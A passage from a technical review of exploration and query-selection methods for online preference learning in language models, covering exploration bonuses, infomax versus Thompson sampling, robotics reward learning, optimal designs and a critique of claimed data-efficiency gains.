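The standard theoretical bonus is the value of the reward function, as in VPO, and Li and colleagues prove that it fails the test. They describe the general failure as a pull back towards the reference policy, but for the usual KL penalty they show only that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This is because training can raise the value by any amount by shifting the zero point, which adds the same constant to every reward, so the bonus doesn't push it to change the differences between responses.

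The bonus also pulls the policy toward the reference under other penalties. If we replace the usual penalty with forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the bonus in the two-response case becomes 0.99 ln(π(A) / 0.99) + 0.01 ln(π(B) / 0.01). This is highest when the policy equals the reference. Apart from a constant, it is XPO's penalty with the sign reversed.

The objection is more serious for the general theory than for the working algorithms. Mei and colleagues' calibration rule removes the freedom to add a constant, so the no-effect result doesn't apply to VPO as they define it. Li and colleagues themselves show that the bonuses used in XPO and SELM fit within their corrected framework.

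Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) adds a correction for the reference policy inside the value term. In its simplest form, under the usual KL penalty, it subtracts the probability that the policy assigns to responses generated by the reference policy. They apply it only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. They prove that the bonus passes the test for a family of divergences, but they don't bound the number of queries. The test is also rough, because the value of a rare response can already be obvious to a judge, as it is with garbled text.

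### Which opponent makes a comparison informative?

Even when a bonus leads the policy to generate a good rare response, comparing it may provide little information, because that also depends on the response it is paired with. Li and Yan give an example with three responses, which could score 0, 6 and 8. The reference policy nearly always generates the worst. XPO pairs each new response with one from the reference policy, so the response that scores 6 wins 99.75% of its comparisons and the one that scores 8 wins 99.97%. Telling them apart this way would take very many queries. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

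Suppose the reference policy generates each of the two good responses once in 1,000 attempts. Li and Yan's result then implies that this kind of sampling has at least a 1 in 64 chance of staying at least 0.01 below the best objective value for 1,000 rounds. That probability and that gap are both small, so the result matters mostly because it shows how long the failure can last.

VPO doesn't use a fixed opponent, but it can fail differently. In Li and Yan's other example, one response is worth 1 and two are worth 0, and the calibration policy favours the good one. If the first query misses the good response, that response's advantage over the other two remains unknown. Optimism then assigns high rewards to the other two, and VPO keeps comparing them with each other, which provides no information about the good one. With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least half a point below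 the best objective for ½ × exp(R / β) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when R is ten times β.

Their repair uses the latest policy as the calibration policy and compares one response from each of the two most recent policies, so the opponent improves along with the policy. Total regret grows as T to the power (β + 1) / (β + 2), which is almost the square root of T when β is 0.01. The other factors in the bound are polynomial in the reward range and the number of possible responses, provided the reference policy doesn't rank responses too differently from people. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses and no prompts. Language models can generate an astronomical number of responses, so the bound has little direct bearing on them.

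Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential scaling to the same flattening of the Bradley–Terry curve. Converting an error in predicted win probability into an error in reward requires dividing by the curve's slope, P(1 − P), which falls to about 0.0025 at a reward gap of 6. Xie and colleagues had considered exponential scaling intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

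Chen and colleagues avoid it with a method called SE-POPO, which works in stages:

1. It fixes an opponent policy, at first the reference policy.
2. It trains a new policy with a bonus for the predicted probability of beating that opponent.
3. It makes the trained policy the next opponent and repeats.

Each stage only needs to produce a policy better than its opponent by a constant amount, so about R stages are enough. The number of queries grows with R⁷. When R is 5, this factor is about 78,000, while the corresponding factor in XPO's bound, exp(4R), is about 485 million. These are worst-case limits, and the rest of each bound differs too. Chen and colleagues assume that the reward class contains the true reward, that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and that β is very small.

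They tested a simpler version of the bonus. The full bonus requires fresh responses throughout training, which was too slow, so they kept only the half that penalizes the opponent's responses. This makes the tested version similar to XPO's bonus.

They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, compared with 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The direction of this difference fits the theory. The average rewards reported for the same runs show the opposite order in the third round, but the two values appear to be swapped, because one of them matches the value given for the standard DPO run elsewhere in the paper.

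### Bonuses based on past comparisons

XPO's bonus treats a reference response the same way whether the judge has seen many similar comparisons or none. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) brings back an explicit uncertainty term. Its method, DEPO, represents each query by the difference between the two responses' features, which come from the starting model's last layer. It computes a confidence radius that is large for differences unlike those in past queries. If the two responses in every query differ by one unit along the same direction, the radius is proportional to 1 / √(1 + n) after n queries, so it halves after 3 queries and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 99.

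The theory is less convincing than the idea. For rewards that are linear in d features, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to d√T, with a factor that is still exponential in their limit on the reward parameters. In their second bound, √(d / γ) replaces d, where γ measures how evenly the queries cover the feature space. Under their own assumptions, this bound cannot be tighter than the first, apart from logarithmic factors, although they say it can. Feature differences have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and √(d / γ) is at least d.

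The printed training formula also probably has the wrong sign. It rewards a higher probability for the opponent's responses, whereas Chen and colleagues' formula rewards a lower one. A larger radius weakens the effect in both. With Chen and colleagues' sign, the penalty would be weakest for the least explored comparisons, which fits the stated aim.

### How much do the bonuses gain?

Most of these experiments train a small open model for three rounds and use a reward model as the judge. The table gives final win rates, in percent, on held-out prompts similar to the training prompts.

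| Experiment | DPO | SELM | VPO | XPO | Newer bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | – | – | 73.0 | SE-POPO 73.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 73.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 72.4 | GEB 74.3 to 75.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 79.7 | GEB 79.7 to 81.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72.5 | – | – | 72.9 | DEPO 74.1 |

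XPO scores from 0.7 points below DPO to 1.3 points above it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SELM, VPO and XPO each beat DPO with one starting model and lose to it with the other. The newer bonuses always do better, but each result comes from the team that proposed the bonus.

The gains look larger on public chat benchmarks, where a different model judges the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts win rates for response length, Xie and colleagues report 29.4% for XPO and 27.3% for DPO. They caution that a different random seed can change such results by 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues report 40.1% for SE-POPO, 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. In their experiments, SE-POPO and XPO also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, which they attribute to the penalty. A longer response has a lower total probability, so penalizing probability favours length.

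The weight of the bonus matters about as much as its form. DEPO's win rate fell from 74.1% to 72.2% when Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of the recommended weight, and to 72.4% when they used double the recommended weight. Both win rates are slightly below plain DPO's.

A bonus should help most when the reference policy rarely generates a good answer. Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not solve within two attempts. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one wrong solution. Across three test sets, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the new bonuses. The gain was much larger than in the chat experiments.

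Zhang and colleagues' programming results are more mixed. The judge preferred whichever program passed more tests, and the score was the share of problems solved on the first attempt. DEPO scored 62.5% on easy problems, compared with 57.6% for DPO, and 18.8% on medium ones, compared with 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems, the gain was only one percentage point, from 8.7% to 9.7%.

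## Why can information-seeking lead early and fall behind later?

Infomax picks the comparison whose answer is expected to give the reward model the most information. When Dwaracherla and colleagues tried it on a language model, it did very well in the early batches but later performed far worse than double Thompson sampling. The most likely reason is that many of the answers it collected were irrelevant to which response the agent should return. Evidence from robotics supports this explanation, but the experiment itself doesn't rule out several others.

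### The experiment

Every rule used the set-up described earlier: a fixed Gemini Nano, 100 candidates per prompt, batches of 32 queries, a simulated judge built on Gemini Pro, and a buffer of the latest 3,200 comparisons. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the ensemble of ten small networks, while Boltzmann exploration used a single one. The win rates of the resulting best-of-100 agents are averages over five random seeds.

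The active rules learned faster than passive sampling and reached higher win rates. Double Thompson sampling performed best, matching the performance of 30,000 passive queries with about 3,000.

The buffer complicates that comparison because it held only 3,200 answers. Double Thompson sampling reached this level after about 3,000 queries, before it had discarded any answers. The passive agent, after 30,000 queries, was training on only about the latest tenth of its answers. Its weights still retained something from the earlier ones, but a larger buffer might have helped it more than it would have helped double Thompson sampling.

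The size of the saving also depends on the win rate at which it is measured. All the curves appear to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Once the passive curve is nearly flat, reaching a slightly higher win rate requires thousands of extra passive queries, while a rule whose curve is still rising gets there quickly. They suggest that the advantage grows with the amount of feedback and could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. But they call the supporting plots inconclusive, and a ratio measured near a plateau is a poor basis for extrapolation.

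All of this depends on the simulated judge, which both answered the queries and scored the finished agents. The judge agreed with about 76% of the human choices in held-out helpfulness data. That was better than the largest models in the paper that introduced the data, but the judge still disagreed with the person on about one choice in four.

On the single prompt described earlier, double Thompson sampling recovered while Boltzmann exploration stayed wrong. The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither agent could have asked about it, and double Thompson sampling recovered because of comparisons on other prompts. Asking about the prompt directly would also have been slow, because with a preference as close as 57.5%, it takes about 120 answers before the majority has a 95% chance of favoring the right response. This case shows what uncertainty estimates can add, but it doesn't explain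 why infomax fell behind, since infomax was not part of the comparison.

### What an answer is worth

Dwaracherla and colleagues offer one tentative explanation: infomax may seek information whether or not it helps to find good responses. The value of information, a standard quantity in decision theory, makes the idea precise:

value of a query = expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now

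The earlier example with five candidate responses shows how much the value of a set of answers can differ from the amount of information it provides. A and B share the highest expected reward, 1.75, so an agent that had to choose a response now would return one of them. If it knew the true function, it would return E, worth 3, under function 1 and a response worth 2 under each of the other three, for an average of 2.25. No set of answers can therefore raise the expected reward by more than 0.5.

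Suppose the agent asks about A and B and the judge picks A. The combined probability of the two functions that rank A above B rises from 50% to 62%, and A's expected reward rises to 1.81. If the judge picks B, B's expected reward rises to 1.81 instead. The query is worth about 0.06 in expected reward.

Comparing B with E is worth more. E wins 22% of the time, and when it does, the probability of function 1 rises from 25% to 93%. The agent then switches to E and expects a reward of 2.63. If B wins, the agent returns B and expects 1.82. The average is 1.99, so the query is worth about 0.24.

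If the agent asks about C and D, the expected reward of A and B stays at 1.75 whichever wins. If C wins, the probability of function 1 rises to 48%, but E's expected reward rises only to 0.38. If D wins, E's expected reward falls. Neither answer changes the agent's choice, so the query has no value by itself.

| Pair | Information about the reward function (bits) | Information about which response is best (bits) | Value (reward) |
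|---|---|---|---|
| C–D | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 |
| D–E | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| B–E | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| A–E | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| C–E | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A–B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Infomax selects C and D, which is the most informative pair but also the least valuable. The average value of the first query, taken over the pairs each rule might pick, is 0.16 under double Thompson sampling, 0.07 under random selection and 0.06 under Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature.

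These figures explain a slow start better than a permanent gap. If the same five responses came up every time, infomax would soon settle the order of C and D, turn to E, and eventually find the best response. For infomax to stay behind, it must keep encountering new comparisons that don't help find the best response. This can happen with a language model, because every prompt brings 100 new candidates and 81% of the possible pairs contain none of the ten best. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't report whether infomax spent its queries on such pairs. One could check by recording how highly the reward model ranked the two responses in each query, or by restricting infomax to the ten highest-scoring candidates and seeing whether the gap closes.

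### Why broad information helps at first

The calculation above counts only an answer's effect on its own prompt. The experiment scored agents on other prompts, so an answer could help only if the reward model generalised from it.

Early in training, information-seeking favours broad questions. For example, a prompt might ask for a soup recipe and get two poor responses, one a well-written paragraph about the history of soup and the other a recipe with half its steps missing. Neither should ever reach a user, but the judge's choice between them shows how much weight to give to relevance and how much to completeness, and the reward model can use that on every later prompt. When the model has almost no data, nearly any comparison between clearly different responses will provide information of this kind. The five-response example shows the effect on a small scale. Neither C nor D can be the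 best response, but comparing them gives 0.36 bits about which response is best, because the function that makes E the best also ranks C above D.

At this stage, the response that each of the ten untrained networks scores highest is more or less arbitrary, so double Thompson sampling compares responses that are close to random picks. Infomax selects the pair on which the networks disagree most, and the responses in such a pair usually differ a great deal in their features. When either response is equally likely to be preferred, a pair with twice the feature difference provides four times the Fisher information.

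The advantage of information-seeking should shrink as the reward model learns the broad distinctions. The strongest of 100 candidates are all relevant and complete, and they differ in finer ways that may not come up in a comparison of two poor responses. By then, double Thompson sampling chooses much more useful comparisons, because the networks all give the poor responses low scores and their scores differ mainly on a few good ones. This explanation fits the order of events in the experiment, though nobody has tested it there.

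### Other possible causes

The buffer could produce the same pattern even if infomax asked no irrelevant questions. After the first 100 batches, each new batch replaces an old one. Infomax rarely repeats a question once the ensemble's members agree on the answer, so the data that produced the agreement eventually leaves the buffer, and the network's predictions on those questions may drift. Double Thompson sampling keeps comparing the current favourites, and the finished agent depends on those comparisons.

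Limited capacity would make this worse. A small network cannot match the judge everywhere, and its training data determine where it fits well. If most of the data concern unusual or poor responses, the network may make its errors on good ones. That would lower the final win rate, whereas irrelevant information alone should only delay reaching it. MacKay's concern about information-based selection, that the model may be unable to represent the true function, applies here. In their tests of uncertainty estimates, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried single networks with up to 2,048 units per layer instead of 128 and saw no substantial improvement, which suggests that width was not the bottleneck. But every network still used Gemini Nano's fixed embeddings, which may leave out features that the much larger judge responds to.

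Infomax is also more sensitive to errors in the uncertainty estimates. A variance estimated from ten independent, roughly normally distributed values has a standard error of about 47% of the true variance, and drawing from the same ten ensemble members 30 times adds no information. Infomax then picks the pair with the largest of 4,950 such estimates, which favours pairs whose variance has been overestimated. Double Thompson sampling uses the same ensemble but needs only the response each member scores highest.

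The amount of training may also have mattered. The researchers tried 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps after each batch. Infomax benefited from more steps, while the other agents got worse beyond some point because they overfitted. If infomax was still improving at 100 steps, the range was too narrow to show its best performance.

Alternatively, the code may have contained the same error as the published infomax algorithm, in which case the rule in the experiment was not infomax. The paper doesn't show whether it did, but the rule's strong early results make a serious error less likely.

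Experiments with a larger buffer, a trainable language model underneath the reward heads, or more gradient steps could separate these causes. Several may have acted together, since a small buffer hurts most when it fills with comparisons that the agent doesn't need.

### Evidence from robotics

Robotics researchers have tested the main explanation more directly. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) start with the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears doesn't affect the choice of route. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas a method that tries to learn the whole reward function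 asks about all four foods.

Their method, information directed reward learning, applies this reasoning in three steps:

1. It draws several plausible reward functions and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that reveals most about this difference.

In the five-response example, the method would select B and E, because B could score anywhere from 1.5 points below E to 4 points above it. A and B never differ by more than half a point, so their order matters little even though it is uncertain.

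Lindner and colleagues compared this method with random queries and with a rule that maximises information about the reward, the counterpart of infomax. In two of their tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one after 20 queries. The standard errors are about 0.5 to 1.

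| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information directed reward learning, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Information directed reward learning, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Maximising information about the reward did no better than choosing queries at random. It spread queries over the whole corridor, including stretches that made no difference to the policy. Information directed reward learning first queried clips near the starting position and moved on to others as the policy improved. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. This comes close to showing directly that information about the reward can be the wrong thing to maximise.

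The result is weaker elsewhere. In a driving simulator, where people or programs compare whole trajectories, the gap between the two information rules was small. In a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, information directed reward learning was faster on average but did worse than random selection in a few tasks. It also took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. Lindner and colleagues note that they designed the method to find a good policy in one environment, and that it may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalises to others. This matters for language models because an assistant meets new prompts all the time, and knowledge that seems irrelevant to its current choice may be useful later.

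*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem. Many robot-learning systems keep a large store of past behaviour and pick clips from it for a judge to compare. Often, the clips on which the reward models disagree most show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. The judge's answers may improve the reward model as a whole but do little for the policy, a problem the paper calls query-policy misalignment.

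The first demonstration uses a simple task in which an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal. Both random selection and selection by ensemble disagreement mostly picked clips from places that the current policy did not visit. Picking clips at random from the latest behaviour led to clearly faster learning. The full method, which also changes how the policy reuses its past experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones, beat two methods based on ensemble disagreement on all six movement tasks. In these tests, a script always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The additions make the full comparison hard to interpret, but recent clips helped by themselves when the parts were added one at a time.

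When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store to explore, performance fell. They argue that such exploration finds high-reward behaviour only by chance and uses up scarce labels. This result supports asking about the agent's current behaviour, but it is little evidence against exploration guided by plausible improvements, which they did not try in that comparison.

The language-model experiment only partly matches the robot case. Gemini Nano generated new candidates for every query, so infomax never worked from outdated behaviour. But the finished agent returned only the highest-scoring of every 100 responses, so a comparison of two mediocre candidates was as far from its actual output as an old clip is from a robot's current behaviour.

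### Rules aimed at the final choice

The obvious fix is to pick the query with the highest value of information, which is the idea behind the knowledge gradient algorithm in bandit research. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows how this can fail. Suppose one lever pays out half the time. Another pays out either 75% or 25% of the time, and the learner gives the better case a probability of 20%. One success on the second lever would raise its expected payout from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. Two successes in a row would raise it to 0.60, enough to change the learner's choice. But the algorithm considers only the value of a single pull, which is zero here, so the learner never pulls the second lever, even with unlimited time.

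The five-response example shows the same weakness, because valuing each answer separately misjudges two of the comparisons. Comparing C with D has no value alone, but together with comparing B with E it raises the expected reward by 0.28, while comparing only B with E raises it by 0.24. Comparing A with B has some value alone but adds nothing when combined with comparing B with E.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy propose instead, gives credit for partial progress. It measures information about which option is best and weighs this against the cost of a poor choice now. At each step it picks the mix of options that minimises

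(expected regret)² / information about which option is best

In the five-response example, comparing C with D now gives half as much information about the best response, while comparing B with E gives as much as before and ranks first. Suppose regret is the 2.25 reward that a fully informed agent would expect, minus the average reward of the two responses shown. The rule then compares A with B in about 80% of queries and B with E in about 20%. A and B are good responses to show a user, while E is riskier but provides more information. A developer who pays annotators can ignore the regret and always ask them to compare B with E.

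Russo and Van Roy give an example of irrelevant information in which a shop may display as many products as it likes. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then finds their favourite. A learner that values both reward and information about the customer's full ranking removes the favourite to discover the second choice, then removes that to discover the third, although nothing it learns could improve the display. Infomax also seeks this irrelevant information, but gives no weight to reward.

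They also construct a case in which Thompson sampling performs badly. One of 1,000 levers pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An extra lever never pays more than 0.5, but the exact amount identifies the winning lever. Thompson sampling never pulls the extra lever, because it cannot be the best, and needs about 500 pulls on average to find the winner. Information-directed sampling identifies the winner with one pull of the extra lever. Double Thompson sampling has the same limitation as Thompson sampling, since it never compares two responses that are both known to be poor, even if the comparison would be very informative. They acknowledge that the case is contrived, but it shows that restricting queries to possible winners can slow learning.

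Information-directed sampling measures the information gained about which option is best, regardless of how much better that option is. Learning whether A or B is better therefore counts as progress even when they are nearly equal. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by seeking information about differences in total reward.

#### Top-two sampling

Top-two Thompson sampling is a simpler rule for finding the best option. Ordinary Thompson sampling spends most of its trials on the favourite once that option is fairly likely to be the best, so it tests the closest rivals slowly. The top-two version draws a favourite and then redraws until a different option ranks first, which keeps close rivals in the trials. Double Thompson sampling, as Dwaracherla and colleagues implemented it, redraws in the same way and sends both responses to the judge, so it can already be seen as a rule for choosing the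 final response well.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps, such as a conversation or a robot's movements. Their algorithm, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL), starts from earlier comparisons and then repeats four steps:

1. It draws two plausible reward functions, each with a plausible model of how the environment responds.
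2. It computes the best policy for each.
3. It runs each policy once and asks the judge which run was better.
4. It updates its beliefs with the answer.

At the end, PSPL returns the best policy under the most probable reward function and environment. The published version has no redrawing step, so both draws can lead to the same policy. This would happen 37.5% of the time in the five-response example. Two runs of the same policy can still differ by chance, but comparing them gives little information about which policy is better.

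Exact beliefs can't feasibly be computed for large models, so the practical version refits the reward model twice on randomly altered data. Each refit keeps each new comparison with probability 75% and each earlier one with probability 60%, and adds random noise to the starting assumptions. The two fits replace the two draws. The method also accounts for the judge's reliability in the earlier data, which a developer has to know or estimate.

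Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the final policy shrinks with the square root of the number of new comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Their bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many situations the agent can face. This second result looks too strong, because with a very reliable judge, 200 earlier comparisons would bring the bound close to zero even for a million unrelated one-step situations, although those comparisons can involve at most 400 of them.

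PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods in two small control tasks, though one of those methods received none of the earlier data. PSPL also beat one of the two methods at generating images that people would prefer. Neither method was an infomax rule, so these results support PSPL as a workable method but don't show that it avoids the problem infomax had.

#### Optimal designs

D-optimal design is a classical statistical method for choosing which measurements to take when each one is expensive. Several researchers have applied it to preference data, where it picks queries to minimise the joint uncertainty about the reward model's weights. For a linear reward model, this means maximising the determinant of the Fisher information summed over all queries.

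Suppose the reward depends on ten independent features, and each query compares two responses that differ in one feature and are equally likely to be preferred. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to the product of the ten query counts, so maximizing it with 100 queries gives each feature ten. If the strongest responses differ in only two features, 80 of the answers don't help compare them. Giving those two features 50 queries each would cut the variance of their weights to a fifth, but the developer first needs some broad data to learn which two features matter.

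Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also criticise D-optimal design for considering how wide the uncertainty about a comparison is but not where it lies. In the five-response example, A's lead over C is between 1.5 and 5 points. That range is wide, but A is ahead throughout it, so there is no need to ask which is better. A's lead over B is between −0.5 and 0.5, a much narrower range, but either response could be better. Infomax partly corrects for this because it measures disagreement about win probabilities, which barely change once one response is far ahead.

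XY-optimal design, which Zhao and Jun describe as suited to finding a single winner, also takes the size of the differences between options into account. For every pair of options, it divides the uncertainty about their difference by the size of that difference, and it allocates queries to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. It therefore uses the most queries to distinguish options that are close, while pairs that are far apart soon need no more.

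Zhao and Jun instead want their method's reward model to predict the winner of every pair. They argue that a model that finds the best of three responses but cannot order the other two is inadequate for alignment. By that standard, the order of C and D matters as much as the order of A and B, and infomax's choice seems much more reasonable. The right standard depends on how the developer uses the scores. A best-of-100 agent needs only the top of the ranking, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of every response the policy generates, including the mediocre ones it produces early in training.

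## What changes when the policy learns while the data comes in?

Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only a reward model and kept the language model fixed. If developers also train the policy during collection, the candidate responses improve while the selection rule is choosing among them. Asghari and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2026. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best agent matched one trained offline on 200,000, and they project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from choosing better pairs.

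### Four ways to use the same judge

All four arms of the experiment start from Gemma 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, and use about 200,000 training prompts. A simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro answers the queries in batches of 64.

| Arm | Who generates the responses | Pair sent to the judge | When the models learn | Final layers of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
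| Offline | Starting policy | Two samples | Once, after all the choices | One linear layer |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | Two samples | From scratch, every 25,600 choices | One linear layer |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | After every 64 choices | One linear layer |
| Online with information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain pair among 16 | After every 64 choices | Small network, plus an ensemble of 100 |

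Each batch in the plain online arm goes through four steps:

1. The policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two random ones per prompt.
2. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
3. The policy learns from the pairs that the judge compared and, for each prompt, from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.
4. The policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. It learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and from the second-highest and second-lowest.

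The policy therefore learns from 256 pairs for every 64 choices. The reward model grades all of them, including the 192 that were selected by score rather than to be shown to the judge. This may be one reason why Asghari and colleagues found the reward model so valuable. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does. Their best result without a reward model was somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online arm.

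### The nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods often improve for a number of batches and then collapse. Developers can go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but in these experiments both remedies led to lower win rates than the method the researchers settled on. They add a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that trains the policy, and call it an affirmative nudge:

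signal = P(this response preferred to the other) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. Without the nudge ε, the two responses receive signals of 0.23 and −0.23. With ε = 0.01, they receive 0.24 and −0.22, and two equally good responses each receive 0.01 instead of 0.

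When responses are sampled directly from the policy, a constant push leaves their probabilities unchanged on average, because more probable responses are drawn more often and so receive more of the pushes. But the researchers collect responses with top-5 sampling, which never draws a token outside the five most probable, so the push favours those five tokens over all the others.

This suggests why the small nudge towards the sampled text works. Without it, the two signals cancel, so training responds only to the gap between the two responses. Training can widen that gap by making both responses less probable, as long as the losing one falls faster. The lost probability then moves to text that neither the judge nor the reward model has assessed. The nudge would counteract that drift.

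### Where does the tenfold saving come from?

The headline result compares the first arm with the last. Offline training needed more than 200,000 choices to reach the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000, a data-efficiency ratio of over 10. The plain online arm lies between them, so the ratio is a product of two factors:

offline queries / exploring queries = (offline queries / online queries) × (online queries / exploring queries)

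The first factor measures the gain from online learning, and the second comes closest to measuring the gain from selection. If the plain online arm needed 50,000 choices to reach the same win rate, online learning would account for a factor of 4 and exploration for 2.5. If it needed 100,000, the factors would be 2 and 5.

Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold gain from online learning and exploration combined, but no separate figure for either. Their win-rate plot does show that exploration adds to the gain from online learning. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, periodic and plain online training both help but still fall short of the exploring agent. If online learning accounts for most of the gain, the tenfold figure greatly overstates the effect of exploration.

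Even the two online arms differ in both their reward models and their selection rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. The plain arm's reward model turns the main network's features into a score with a single linear layer. The exploring arm uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the policy learns from that network's scores. This more flexible reward model might have raised the win rate even with random pairs. The experiment has no online arm with the larger network and random pairs, which would separate the two effects.

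The selection rule affects what the policy learns from as well as what the reward model learns, because the pairs that the judge compares make up a quarter of the pairs in each policy update. The ensemble's 100 members only choose queries. They do not grade responses for the policy, and training them does not change the main network.

Theory gives reasons to expect a large gain from online learning alone, without uncertainty estimates or active selection. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO with Bradley–Terry choices and a simple class of policies, linear in known features. If each batch is large enough, the error of on-policy DPO shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, because each improved policy generates more informative data for the next one. Any learner restricted to responses from the initial policy converges more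 slowly, however it uses them.

The same paper also proposes choosing queries with a sampler based on G-optimal design, a statistical method that aims to reduce the largest remaining prediction uncertainty. With this sampler, the guarantee no longer depends on how well the initial policy covers good responses, and two rounds suffice. Both results assume a much simpler policy than a nine-billion-parameter language model, so they can't determine how to divide the factor of 10.

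### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a curve to the win rates of each of the two agents:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each agent. The formula gives a win rate that is 0.5 at n = a and approaches 1 as n grows. The exponent b determines how quickly losses shrink. If b is 0.2, each doubling of n removes about 13% of the remaining losses.

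To find the data-efficiency ratio, let m be the number of offline choices that gives the same win rate as n choices with exploration. Setting the two curves equal gives

(m / a_off)^(−b_off) = (n / a_exp)^(−b_exp)

and solving for m and dividing by n gives

m / n = (a_off / a_exp) × (n / a_exp)^(b_exp / b_off − 1)

All of the projected growth in the ratio comes from the difference between the two exponents. If they were equal, the ratio would stay at a_off / a_exp however much data the developers collected. To rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the ratio must grow as n to the power 1.18, so b_exp must be about 2.2 times b_off. The measured ratio was somewhat over 10, so the fitted exponents may differ a little less.

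Small errors in those exponents greatly change the projected ratio. If b_off were 10% larger and the ratio at 20,000 choices were still 10, the projected ratio at a million choices would fall from 1,000 to about 460. The original exponents would give a ratio of about 15,000 at 10 million choices, making those choices equivalent to about 150 billion offline choices.

The formula also assumes that both agents' win rates keep approaching 1, which some prompts make impossible. If the starting model already answers a tenth of the prompts as well as anyone could, the judge has no reason to prefer the new agent's answers on those prompts, so the win rate can't exceed 0.95.

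Near the ceiling, the ratio depends on which agent levels off. Suppose the exploring agent followed its curve up to 100,000 choices and then stopped improving. The ratio would be about 66 at that point but would fall to about 7 at a million choices, because the extra 900,000 would not have improved the agent. If offline training levelled off first, at a win rate that the exploring agent exceeds, no number of offline choices could match the exploring agent and the ratio would be infinite. This is quite possible, since the starting policy generates all the offline responses.

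The thousandfold saving is also extrapolated from two fitted curves, far beyond the data. The researchers measured the tenfold saving at 20,000 choices, and the projection extends to a million, 50 times as many. The projected billion offline choices is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the measured comparison, and would require 5,000 comparisons per prompt with the same 200,000 prompts. The Weekly Salt also points out that the whole study depends on one simulator, with no new human choices. The measured saving is reasonable evidence about that simulator.

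### Why did infomax work this time?

"Information-directed exploration" in this experiment is infomax applied to the 120 pairs in a pool of 16. Unlike Russo and Van Roy's similarly named information-directed sampling, which weighs information against regret, it has no regret term. Infomax fell far behind double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment.

The two results are compatible, because infomax still beat passive sampling in 2024. The 2026 comparison was with random selection and did not include double Thompson sampling. Infomax may have been the second-best rule both times.

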